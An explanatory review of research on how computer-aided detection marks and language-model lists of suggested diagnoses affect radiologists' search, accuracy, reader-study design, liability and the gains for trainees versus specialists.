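Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places that may be abnormal. In 2012, Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Wolfe tested its effect on 47 people without medical training, who looked for a target hidden in a noisy image. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people who saw them missed more of the unmarked targets than people who had no marks.

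In the second experiment, the marks were mainly an aid for judging whether an item was a target, which is closer to what a suggested diagnosis does. They produced no benefit and no significant harm. In both experiments, people with marks searched less of the image.

Half of the images in that earlier work contained a target, whereas cancer is rare in screening. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used an artificial task modeled on mammography and found that simple marks impaired detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. An interactive system, which gives information only when the user asks for it, did no such harm.

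One possible reason is that an unmarked image is much less likely to contain a target when targets are rare. Suppose a system marks 75% of targets and never marks anything else. If half of all images contain a target, 20% of the unmarked images do too. If only 1% of all images contain one, about 0.25% of the unmarked images do, and a user soon learns that searching them almost never turns up a target.

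Two studies have since measured how suggestions affect radiologists' gaze. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without a commercial AI system. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The boxes were simulated, but the readers believed an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity had produced them.

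| Effect of the marks | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | No clear change (29.4 to 30.8 seconds) | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time until the eyes reached the lesion | No clear change (3.4 to 3.8 seconds) | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | Up from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Coverage | Down from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | Up by 10.5 percentage points of the lungs |

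Readers in both studies looked at the lesion for longer, but they looked at less of the image in one study and more in the other. Gommers and colleagues, who found the decrease, interpret it as a more efficient search. Their readers seem to have lost little by looking at less of the breast, since overall accuracy improved: the area under the curve, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. However, an average over all the cancers can hide worse performance on the few that a good system misses.

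The rise in coverage on the chest X-rays is weaker evidence. Matsumoto and colleagues always showed the boxes in the first session and removed them in the second, at least two weeks later. The radiologists may have searched less the second time because they had grown used to the task. The researchers also analyzed gaze only for the 96 images in which a box correctly marked the lesion, so their figures can't show whether readers neglect the rest of an image when the box is missing or wrong.

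In 12 of the study's images, there was a lesion but no box. One radiologist found 8 of these lesions in the session without boxes and only 2 in the session with them. The other two found slightly more in the session with boxes (8 against 7, and 7 against 5). The radiologist who found fewer with boxes was also the fastest reader, covered the least of the lungs and agreed with the boxes in 94.6% of all cases. Twelve images and three radiologists are too few for a general conclusion, but it looks as if the same boxes can largely replace one reader's own search but not another's.

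In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening program interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. This 6% drop is unlikely to explain the loss of almost half of the detections, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and been reassured by the absence of a mark. But the fixation rate doesn't show where they looked, and a reader could keep up the same pace while skipping the cancer.

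The readers may also have become less willing to call anything cancer in the second round. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21%, which is hard to explain by the readers following the AI. This reluctance would explain part of both changes.

### Pointing to overlooked regions after the reading

A system can also wait until the radiologist has finished, so that it doesn't disturb the first search, and then point to something the radiologist seems to have missed. People are poor judges of their own search, so a reminder could be useful. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then did no better than guessing when they marked where they had looked. Showing people only their own eye movements didn't help. The newer systems also analyze the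 image.

*Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRaX, a system that uses the chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and a recording of the radiologist's gaze. One program lists the abnormalities in the image, and another lists those in the report. If the first list includes pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the second doesn't, CoRaX treats the effusion as a possible miss. It then estimates when the radiologist was looking at the relevant area and highlights that part of the gaze recording.

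Awasthi and colleagues set out to correct errors in which the reader looked at a lesion but dismissed it or did not recognize it, and this design suits those errors. It is less suited to lesions the reader never looked at, because the highlighted region comes from the reader's own gaze.

The researchers had no collection of real misses with gaze recordings, so they made artificial ones by randomly removing 93 of the 332 abnormalities in the reports for 271 X-rays. CoRaX flagged 71 of the 93 (76.3%) and raised 9 false alarms. The paper's abstract gives 21.3%, which is the 71 as a share of all 332 abnormalities. In a second test, the researchers removed 146 abnormalities that the reports described as uncertain, and CoRaX flagged 115 (78.7%).

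*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, which works without an eye tracker. The radiologist draws boxes around the abnormalities on a chest X-ray, and a detection program draws its own. RADAR flags each of the program's boxes that doesn't overlap with any of the radiologist's. RADAR doesn't name a disease, because radiologists often agree that something is abnormal but disagree about what to call it.

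Vutukuri and colleagues deleted one of the radiologists' boxes in about 30% of the abnormal images. RADAR flagged 204 (78%) of the 263 abnormalities whose boxes were deleted, but only 44% of its flags were correct, which implies about 260 false flags.

These percentages measure how well the programs detect deletions, not the share of errors that radiologists would correct. The deleted abnormalities are probably easier to see than the ones radiologists really miss, because a radiologist had noticed every one of them. In addition, CoRaX's gaze recordings came from readers who had seen and reported the abnormality. A reader who missed it might have looked at it more briefly or not at all.

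The second is that no radiologist responded to the flags. The CoRaX researchers worked out "acceptance" from the original reports, and *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, counted every correct flag as accepted by definition. Real readers would reject some correct flags, particularly for lesions they had already considered and dismissed, and accept some false ones. Nobody has measured how often they would do either. As an invented example, if readers accepted 60% of RADAR's correct flags and 10% of its false ones, they would correct 122 of the 263 misses (46%, not 78%) and add 26 false findings.

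### From a mark to a written diagnosis

Unlike a mark, which usually gives little besides a location, a written diagnosis names a disease without showing where it is. It therefore shouldn't be expected to produce the quick jump to the lesion that Matsumoto and colleagues recorded. *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems* reports an experiment that supports this. Fifty students looked for a letter T among Ls in imitation breast scans with 13 layers. Circles around likely targets raised the hit rate by an average of 39% and saved about 17 seconds per search, compared with either no help or a written rating of whether a target was present.

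However, a T could be anywhere, so the students could not tell from the written rating where to look. A radiologist who sees the suggestion "aneurysm" knows to follow the arteries. How much a name helps the search must depend on what the reader knows about the disease. For a disease spread throughout the lungs, the name gives even an expert little help in deciding where to look.

The harm from unmarked lesions probably carries over in part to lists of suggested diagnoses. A reader may treat a disease missing from the list like an unmarked spot and feel safe not looking for it. But a list doesn't divide the image into marked and unmarked areas, and if it names several diseases that typically appear in different places, the reader might search more of the image. A single name seems more likely to narrow the search.

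In systems like BRAINSTORM that work from written findings, the radiologist has usually found the main abnormality before the system suggests a diagnosis. The suggestion can then affect where they look only if they return to the images. An eye tracker could show whether readers who see "abscess" go back to check the center of the mass or change the diagnosis without looking again, which would mean they were treating the suggestion itself as evidence.

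## How the effect on readers is measured

Most of the evidence on diagnostic suggestions comes from reader studies, experiments in which people interpret the same cases with and without an aid. The results depend heavily on how researchers make that comparison and which cases they choose. A list of suggested diagnoses that helps with a set of hard cases can do more harm than good in everyday work, even if readers respond to it in the same way.

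### Before and after the advice

In the simplest design, the reader gives a diagnosis, sees the list and answers again, so every change of mind is visible. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing software that marks abnormalities, notes that the reader's normal variation also hardly affects the comparison, because the two answers come so close together.

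But the second answer also benefits from a second look at the images. Suppose readers get 60 of 100 cases right at first and 70 after seeing a list. If a control group reaches 64 by looking again without the list, the list accounts for only 6 of the 10 extra correct answers. Without a control group, researchers would attribute all 10 to the list. This problem also affects part of the experiment with 227 radiologists. As Martin notes, 35 of them saw the AI's predictions only during a second review of the same 50 cases, so the comparison combines the effect of the AI with that of seeing the case again.

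In the experiment by Kourtidis and colleagues, family doctors changed about half of their diagnoses when given the list, but they changed nearly as many when given only the additional information about the patient. Without this control, the list would have seemed to cause all of the changes.

The FDA also warns that readers who know help is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which makes the aid look better than it is. It suggests picking some cases at random to be read only without the aid, and telling readers which ones only after they have answered. This gives readers a reason to take the first answer seriously, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from a second look.

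*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) used the before-and-after design with six radiologists and 375 chest X-rays. With the more sensitive of two software settings, the radiologists found 92.0% of the lung opacities (nodules, masses and consolidations), up from 88.7%. They correctly cleared 52.3% of the patients without opacities, down from 54.8%. The researchers did not control for repeated exposure.

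The radiologists reread all the cases a month later with the other setting, so there are two sets of unaided readings. They correctly cleared 54.8% of the patients without opacities in one set and 59.1% in the other. This difference of 4.3 percentage points, with no software involved, is larger than any change that followed the software's advice on opacities. A difference between readings from different days may therefore not be due to the software.

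### Two sessions with a break

In a crossover study, readers interpret each case once with the aid and once without, in separate sessions. A washout period between the sessions is meant to let them forget the images, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Half of the cases or readers start with the aid and the rest without it, so that any general difference between the sessions cancels out.

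Suppose a list adds 5 percentage points to accuracy, and practice adds 3 points in whichever session comes second. Readers who start without the list do 8 points better with it, while those who start with the list do only 2 points better with it. The average of 8 and 2 is 5, the true effect. If everyone starts without the list, the study will report an effect of 8 points.

Some researchers keep the order fixed anyway. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists always read 100 brain MRI cases first without the model's prediction and then with it later the same week. The researchers reasoned that readers who saw the prediction first might remember it. That concern is sensible, but readers may also remember a scan from a few days earlier, and the design can't separate the model's effect from the effect of having seen the scan before.

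Participants drop out of studies during long breaks. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of the 68 people enrolled did not return after a 28-day washout, 7 from the group that started without AI and 10 from the group that started with it. If those who found the task hardest were the most likely to leave, the remaining 51 may respond to AI differently than the full group would have.

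It is also hard to tell from a crossover study what the advice did in a particular case because, as with the pathologists' estimates of tumor cells, some answers would have changed between sessions anyway. These changes tend to cancel out in the average, so the net effect is more reliable than the separate counts of diagnoses that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Separate groups or separate cases

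Readers can't be influenced by their memory of a case if they see it only once. In one design described in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases. The cases were randomly assigned to four conditions, 15 to each: with and without AI, and with and without the patient's history. Because no reader answers the same case twice, the researchers can't see individual changes of mind. They can measure an average rise in accuracy of two points, for example, but can't tell whether readers corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 50 and introduced 30.

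Researchers can also compare two ways of presenting advice by assigning readers to different groups, because a reader who has got used to one routine might carry its habits into the other. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 radiologists in two groups read the same images under different workflows. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, but with only nine or ten people in each, one unusually good reader can noticeably change a group's average.

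### Studies in real practice

Readers in a laboratory study know that no patient depends on their answer. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* lists this as its most important limitation, since its radiologists faced no legal, financial or ethical consequences for a mistake. Readers who know they are being tested also usually detect more disease and raise more false alarms, according to the mammography study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*.

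The cases are often unusual too. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found that 11 of 51 studies deliberately selected difficult cases, and 4 increased the share of patients with the disease. The median number of readers was six.

A prospective study avoids these problems by following radiologists while they treat real patients. Its great weakness is that nobody knows the right answers at the time. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that a missed abnormality is discovered only if it appears on a later scan or causes symptoms. Collecting the data for one randomized trial of mammography software took more than seven years. When software suggests a list of diagnoses, a biopsy might establish the correct one, but doctors order biopsies partly based on the radiologist's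 report. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy would therefore leave out many whom the radiologist wrongly reassured.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a prospective mammography program that avoided part of this difficulty. AI checked the mammograms of women whom two readers had already cleared, and an arbitrator reviewed the ones it flagged. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, which were clearly gains because both readers had missed them. The software could only add recalls, so it could not cause a cancer that the readers had found to be missed. A list of suggestions shown before the final diagnosis could still lead a radiologist to abandon a correct one.

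### What counts as an improvement

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the reader's first diagnosis is right. *Top-k accuracy* is the share in which the right diagnosis is among the reader's first k. Top-k accuracy is useful in radiology because a differential diagnosis can lead to the right test even if its first entry is wrong. But readers can also raise their top-k accuracy just by copying the system's suggestions into their lists.

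Suppose a reader working alone names one diagnosis per case and is right in 60 of 100 cases. With a list on the screen, the reader keeps that diagnosis first and copies two more from the list. If the copied diagnoses include the right one in half of the 40 cases the reader got wrong, top-3 accuracy rises to 80%, even though the reader hasn't judged whether any of them fits the images. The score can't fall, because top-3 accuracy doesn't penalize added wrong diagnoses.

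Readers score higher when they can give more diagnoses, even without advice. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers, nine of them board-certified radiologists, to diagnose 23 musculoskeletal cases from written reports by choosing a first and a second diagnosis from six options. Their first choice was right in 86.5% of answers, and one of the two was right in 93.5%. When the first choice was wrong, the second was therefore right about half the time, compared with a fifth for a random guess among the other five options. A study should at least ask for the same number of diagnoses with and without the list. Readers can still copy their lower-ranked diagnoses from the list, so top-1 accuracy is the better test of their judgment.

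An average can hide what happened to individual diagnoses. In a *helpful change*, the reader replaces a wrong diagnosis with a right one after advice, and in a *harmful change*, the reader does the reverse. The rate of helpful changes should be calculated over the diagnoses that were wrong before advice, and the rate of harmful changes over those that were right, because only those diagnoses could have changed in that way.

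*Adherence* is the share of cases in which the reader's final diagnosis matches the system's. It is of little use unless researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two readers each agree with it in 76 of those 80. In the 20 cases where it is wrong, one reader agrees with it 14 times and the other 4 times. Their overall adherence is 90% and 80%, but the first accepts 70% of the wrong advice and the second 20%. Even these separate rates don't prove that the system influenced the readers, who may have reached the same diagnoses alone. Song and colleagues tested how selectively readers used an LLM's help by setting up a more accurate and a less accurate version of that help. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases in the experiment, which is described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

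Higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy matches it. Martin measured this as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. But overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others, so the gap can be zero even for a reader whose confidence is useless as a guide to whether they are right. When Martin used a measure that compares confidence with accuracy in ten bands, the link between good calibration and benefit from AI was no longer statistically significant.

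Reading time seems easier to measure, although Tomiyama and colleagues had to discard 25 of 9,000 readings because the recorded end time was before the start time. In a before-and-after study, the reader already knows the images when the advice appears, so the second reading will usually be quick. Its length can't show how long a single reading with the list would take.

### Why 460 answers may be worth only 81

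Reader studies produce many answers from few cases. Bosbach and colleagues compared their ten readers with ten runs of ChatGPT-4.0 (they did not test whether the model helped anyone), which gave 460 answers about 23 cases. A difficult case causes many wrong answers at once, so these are not 460 independent pieces of evidence. The correlation between answers to the same case was 0.247, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were always right or wrong together. The *design effect* expresses the cost:

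design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × α

Here m is the number of answers per case and α is the correlation. With 20 answers per case, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.247, or 5.7. Dividing 460 by 5.7 gives an effective sample of about 81 answers.

Adding readers would barely have increased the effective sample size. Doubling the answers per case to 40 would raise it only to about 87, and no number of readers could raise it above 93. Doubling the cases to 46 would raise it to about 161, so the researchers recommend that future studies add cases rather than readers.

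Ignoring the correlation can make a chance difference look real. In this study, the model's first choice was right more often than the readers' (95.7% against 86.5%), and the difference remained statistically significant after correction, though only just. When the researchers took the majority answer on each side, the readers and the model each got 22 of the 23 cases right.

In studies of advice, a case that is hard without a list is usually hard with one too, so comparing the two conditions on the same cases loses less precision than the design effect of 5.7 suggests. But answers from the same reader can also be correlated. Bosbach and colleagues found almost no such correlation, though their readers were mostly specialists choosing from six options without help. Readers seem to differ much more in how they respond to advice, as they did in the hospital system that introduced AI for blood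 clots in the lungs. A study with six readers could easily include too many who accept almost any advice, even if each of them read many cases.

### How a useful list can lower accuracy

Suppose radiologists read 1,000 routine studies and diagnose 96% of them correctly without the list. The list contains the right diagnosis for 60% of their errors, and they adopt it in half of those cases. It also leads them to abandon 2% of their correct diagnoses. The table compares this with a set of 1,000 hard cases, 60% of which they diagnose correctly without the list. All the figures are invented.

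| | Routine work | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the list | 960 | 600 |
| Wrong without the list | 40 | 400 |
| Errors for which the list has the right diagnosis | 24 | 240 |
| Helpful changes | 12 | 120 |
| Harmful changes | 19 | 12 |
| Net change in right diagnoses | −7 | +108 |

The readers respond to the list in the same way in both columns. Accuracy rises from 60% to almost 71% in the hard cases. It falls slightly in routine work because readers start with 24 correct diagnoses for every error, so they have far more chances to abandon a right diagnosis than to correct a wrong one.

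The list breaks even when helpful and harmful changes are equally common:

break-even rate of harmful change = (share wrong × share of errors on the list × share adopted) / share right

For routine work, accuracy falls if readers abandon more than 1.25% of their right diagnoses (0.04 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.96). For the hard cases, the limit is 20%. With a harmful-change rate of 2%, the list would raise accuracy only where radiologists working alone were right less than about 94% of the time.

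A typical reader study can't measure such a small rate. If a radiologist is right in 60 of 100 hard cases, one harmful change gives a rate of 1.7%, which is above the limit for routine work.

The calculation assumes that readers behave the same way in both settings, which may overstate the list's harm. Routine cases are easier, so readers may be more confident in their right diagnoses and abandon fewer than 2% of them. But the assumption that the list includes the right diagnosis for 60% of routine errors is generous. Patel and colleagues classed only about a quarter of the errors in their neuroradiology sample as interpretive. If a list could help with only those, readers would correct 3 of the 40 errors instead of 12, and the break-even rate would drop to about 0.3%.

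Errors also differ in seriousness. With 12 diagnoses corrected and 19 made wrong, the list would still do more good than harm if the errors it corrected were on average more than 1.6 times as harmful as those it caused. A list that mostly corrected missed abscesses, and mostly led readers to confuse two harmless cysts, would easily meet this condition.

### Costs that accuracy leaves out

If a radiologist keeps the right diagnosis but orders another scan to rule out something on the list, a measure of diagnostic accuracy shows no change. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel analyzed 40,285 decisions about treatment or follow-up from the experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up when they had AI predictions than when they had only the patient's history. Some of those patients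 may have needed the extra care.

In the chest X-ray study by Tomiyama and colleagues, with the more sensitive setting, on average each radiologist found opacities in 4.5 more of the 139 patients who had them and wrongly reported them in 6 more of the 236 who didn't. A false report of a lung nodule may well lead to a CT scan and sometimes a biopsy. Researchers can't count these procedures in reader studies that use old cases, because the patients' care is already over.

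Lists of suggested diagnoses may also make radiologists hedge more, though nobody appears to have measured this. A radiologist who would have written "high-grade glioma" might instead write "high-grade glioma, although lymphoma and abscess cannot be excluded". Top-1 accuracy stays the same and top-3 accuracy may rise, but the treating doctor has a less useful report and two more diseases to rule out.

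Legal risk may push radiologists in this direction. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when a radiologist missed a brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient if the story didn't mention AI, half did if the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly three-quarters did if the AI had found it.

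Telling jurors about the AI's mistakes made them more lenient toward the radiologist. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to one-third when they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

The order of reading also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, in which the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. The patient in the story then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available.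 The figure was 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

People may be more forgiving of a doctor who rejects unusual advice than of one who rejects standard advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German adults and German physicians about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject it than to accept it. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave rejecting it an average rating of 4.74 and accepting it 5.45. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. People might respond similarly when a doctor rejects a less likely diagnosis, although a diagnosis is either right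 or wrong in a way that a dose is not.

The patient was harmed in all of these scenarios, and participants judged a short written story without hearing evidence or deliberating as a real jury would. None of the scenarios involved a list of diagnoses. A list of five would leave a record of at least four that the radiologist didn't choose, and a lawyer could point to whichever turned out to be right. The safest response for the radiologist might be to mention them all and recommend tests. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that when radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI, patients have to go through the extra tests and the worry that comes with them.

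## Do readers do better with a list of alternatives?

In most published tests, readers become more accurate when they see a language model's list of diagnoses. Trainees tend to gain a lot and specialists much less. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this on radiology cases, nearly all of them brain MRI scans. All six showed readers the diagnoses the model ranked most likely, so they only indirectly test BRAINSTORM's idea of suggesting less likely ones.

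### Lists based on the reader's own description

Severin Schramm and colleagues in Munich compared 12 readers at three levels of experience on 40 brain MRI scans with confirmed diagnoses, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. Four readers were neuroradiologists, four were radiology trainees, and four were neurology or neurosurgery trainees with no formal training in radiology. Each reader described the main finding in writing and named three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested three diagnoses based on that description, and the reader could revise their original answer.

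Top-three accuracy rose by 19.4 percentage points among the neurology and neurosurgery trainees, 14.7 points among the radiology trainees and 4.4 points among the neuroradiologists. The neuroradiologists' gain was about 7 more correct answers out of 160 and was not statistically significant. The team's preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, also reports a statistical model of all 12 readers in which more experience was associated with less benefit.

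The paradox in the title is that the model was most accurate with descriptions from the readers who needed it least. The researchers gave the same descriptions to GPT-4.1 and two other LLMs. The models' top-three accuracy was 78.8–83.8% with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, 71.8–77.6% with the radiology trainees' and 63.2–67.1% with those of the neurology and neurosurgery trainees. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions as the most correct and complete. The models weren't given the scans, so a poor description limited what they could suggest.

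With the list, the neurology and neurosurgery trainees reached 62.6% and the radiology trainees 74.4%, which made both groups about as accurate as the models alone. They might have done just as well by submitting the model's list unchanged. The neuroradiologists gained the least, rising from 83.1% to 87.5%, but they scored higher than any of the models and may have been the only group whose own judgment improved on the list.

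A study of chest imaging in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* used a similar design. Five thoracic radiologists and five trainees each chose a diagnosis for 93 complex cases and described the key findings. According to OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from the description alone. The medical education site Omnicuris reports that the trainees' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2% in a second session with the model's output, but the thoracic radiologists' did not change significantly.

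In the chest study, the model's accuracy also depended on who described the scan. It was right in 67.3% of cases with the specialists' descriptions, 60.4% with the trainees' and 52.7% when it interpreted the images itself. The trainees' final accuracy of 65.2% was higher than the 60.4% the model achieved with their descriptions, so they cannot have copied its first choice every time. According to the journal's podcast page, AJR (2026), using an LLM can hinder performance as well as improve it.

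### Lists based on information the reader lacked

In two other studies, the model worked from better material than a busy reader's notes. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested two neuroradiologists and three radiology trainees on 127 brain tumors that pathologists had confirmed. The readers saw one slide of representative images for each patient, along with the patient's age and sex. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same slide and a structured report by another neuroradiologist, who had reviewed the full scan. The readers named up to three diagnoses, saw the model's three and could then revise their own.

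With the list, the specialists' top-three accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.2% and the trainees' from 62.5% to 81.1%, both statistically significant gains. But the specialists' first choice was right in 69.3% of cases without the list and 71.3% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trainees' first-choice accuracy rose from 48.0% to 58.8%.

Part of these gains must come from the structured report. Someone who has seen one slide is likely to benefit from a list based on a specialist's reading of the whole scan, even if the model contributes little. Song and colleagues also point out that some terms in the report may be closely associated with particular tumors, which would make the diagnosis much easier for the model.

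Wang and colleagues, who compared ten LLMs on brain MRI reports, also ran a reader study. Three junior radiologists (two to four years' experience) and three senior ones (nine to twelve years') made diagnoses from the written findings of 500 reports, without seeing the images. They did this first alone and then, at least six weeks later, with DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning. One junior radiologist mistook a brain abscess for a tumor the first time and diagnosed it correctly the second time.

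Average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, counting a case as right only if the radiologist got every diagnosis right. Reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. This is the largest improvement for a group that included specialists, but it covers only one part of a radiologist's work, diagnosing from written findings. A radiologist working from another person's findings can't check the model's suggestion against the scan, and language models perform best on text.

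In this study, 128 of the 500 cases had a different outcome with the model's help, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. Another 362 were right both with and without it, and 10 were wrong both times. If all 24 cases that got worse had been right before, the radiologists corrected 104 of 114 errors (91%) and changed 24 of 386 right answers to wrong ones (6%). These rates are approximate because the counts imply an unaided accuracy of 77%, slightly above the average that Wang and colleagues report.

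Even a harmful-change rate of 6% would be too high for routine work because, by the break-even calculation, a list with these effects would lower the accuracy of radiologists who were already right more than about 94% of the time. The rate of harmful changes caused by the list is probably lower, because some answers would have changed over six weeks without any advice.

The study can't show whether a longer list helped readers more, because list length depended on the type of case. Readers saw one diagnosis for straightforward cases and three for cases that might involve a harder condition, such as a tumor or an abscess. Wang and colleagues reasoned that extra diagnoses in easy cases would waste time and attention, which seems sensible. DeepSeek-R1 alone did much better with three diagnoses than with one, but that test didn't involve readers.

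### Language models against internet search

*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with ordinary internet search, because trainees already have that when they are stuck on a case. Six radiology trainees, with an average of about six months' experience of brain MRI, each read 40 difficult cases in which an arrow marked the abnormality. They used internet search for half of the cases and Perplexity, a web-searching chatbot running on GPT-4, for the other half. They could also check the chatbot's suggestions with an ordinary search.

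The right diagnosis was among the trainees' top three in 61.4% of cases with the chatbot and 46.5% with internet search alone. Reading time and confidence were about the same. Each trainee read each case only once, so a second look at the images can't explain the difference.

The chatbot named an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case, and the trainees had to choose among them. When the right diagnosis was among its suggestions, the trainees included it in their own answer in 60 of 73 cases (82%). When it wasn't, they still found it in 10 of 40 (25%). Cases that the chatbot can solve are probably also easier to solve with a search engine, so the gap between these percentages doesn't measure the effect of the list. With equal numbers of cases, the trainees gave 70 right answers with the chatbot and 53 without it, so most of the 60 would probably have been right anyway.

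The trainees' descriptions caused some of the failures. One trainee asked about shrinkage of the whole brain when only the head of the caudate nucleus, a small structure, had shrunk. The chatbot also made false statements in 11.5% of cases, and a request for sample images of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain disease, returned pictures of the prime minister of India.

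The same group then tested whether trainees could learn to ask the chatbot better questions (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*). Nine trainees with less than six months in neuroradiology read three sets of ten brain MRI cases. Their top-three accuracy was 32.2% with internet search, 44.8% with the chatbot and 62.5% with the chatbot after a tutorial of at most ten minutes. The difference between internet search and the chatbot without a tutorial was not statistically significant.

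The tutorial advised the trainees to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its location, and to leave out irrelevant medical history. It also warned them that loaded terms can skew the answer. "Juxtacortical", for example, means next to the brain's outer layer, but it is very strongly associated with multiple sclerosis. The trainees received a template for requesting three ranked diagnoses with explanations. Before the tutorial, about two-thirds of their queries were just keywords, as in a search engine, compared with fewer than one in twenty afterwards.

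The tutorial appears to have raised accuracy more than the chatbot itself did, by 17.7 points compared with 12.6. But the session with the tutorial always came last. The study ran for almost three months, and the trainees averaged only about two months' experience in neuroradiology, so they may simply have become better at reading brain scans.

### Why specialists seem to gain less

The table summarizes the results. For the two studies by Kim and colleagues, "without the list" means with internet search. The last column gives the net share of errors that disappeared. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, half of the errors are gone.

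| Study | Readers | Measure | Without the list | With the list | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex brain MRI, *The Expertise Paradox* | 4 neurology or neurosurgery trainees | Top three | 43.2% | 62.6% | 34% |
| | 4 radiology trainees | Top three | 59.6% | 74.4% | 37% |
| | 4 neuroradiologists | Top three | 83.1% | 87.5% | 26% |
| Brain tumors, Song and colleagues | 3 radiology trainees | Top three | 62.5% | 81.1% | 50% |
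| | 2 neuroradiologists | Top three | 80.7% | 90.2% | 49% |
| | 3 radiology trainees | First choice | 48.0% | 58.8% | 21% |
| | 2 neuroradiologists | First choice | 69.3% | 71.3% | 7% |
| Chest imaging, Omnicuris | 5 radiology trainees | First choice | 56.8% | 65.2% | 19% |
| | 5 thoracic radiologists | First choice | – | No significant change | – |
| Brain MRI reports, Wang and colleagues | 6 radiologists | All diagnoses right | 74.6% | 90.6% | 63% |
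| Brain MRI, Kim and colleagues | 6 radiology trainees | Top three | 46.5% | 61.4% | 28% |
| Brain MRI, Kim and colleagues, no tutorial | 9 radiology trainees | Top three | 32.2% | 44.8% | 19% |
| Brain MRI, Kim and colleagues, after tutorial | 9 radiology trainees | Top three | 32.2% | 62.5% | 45% |

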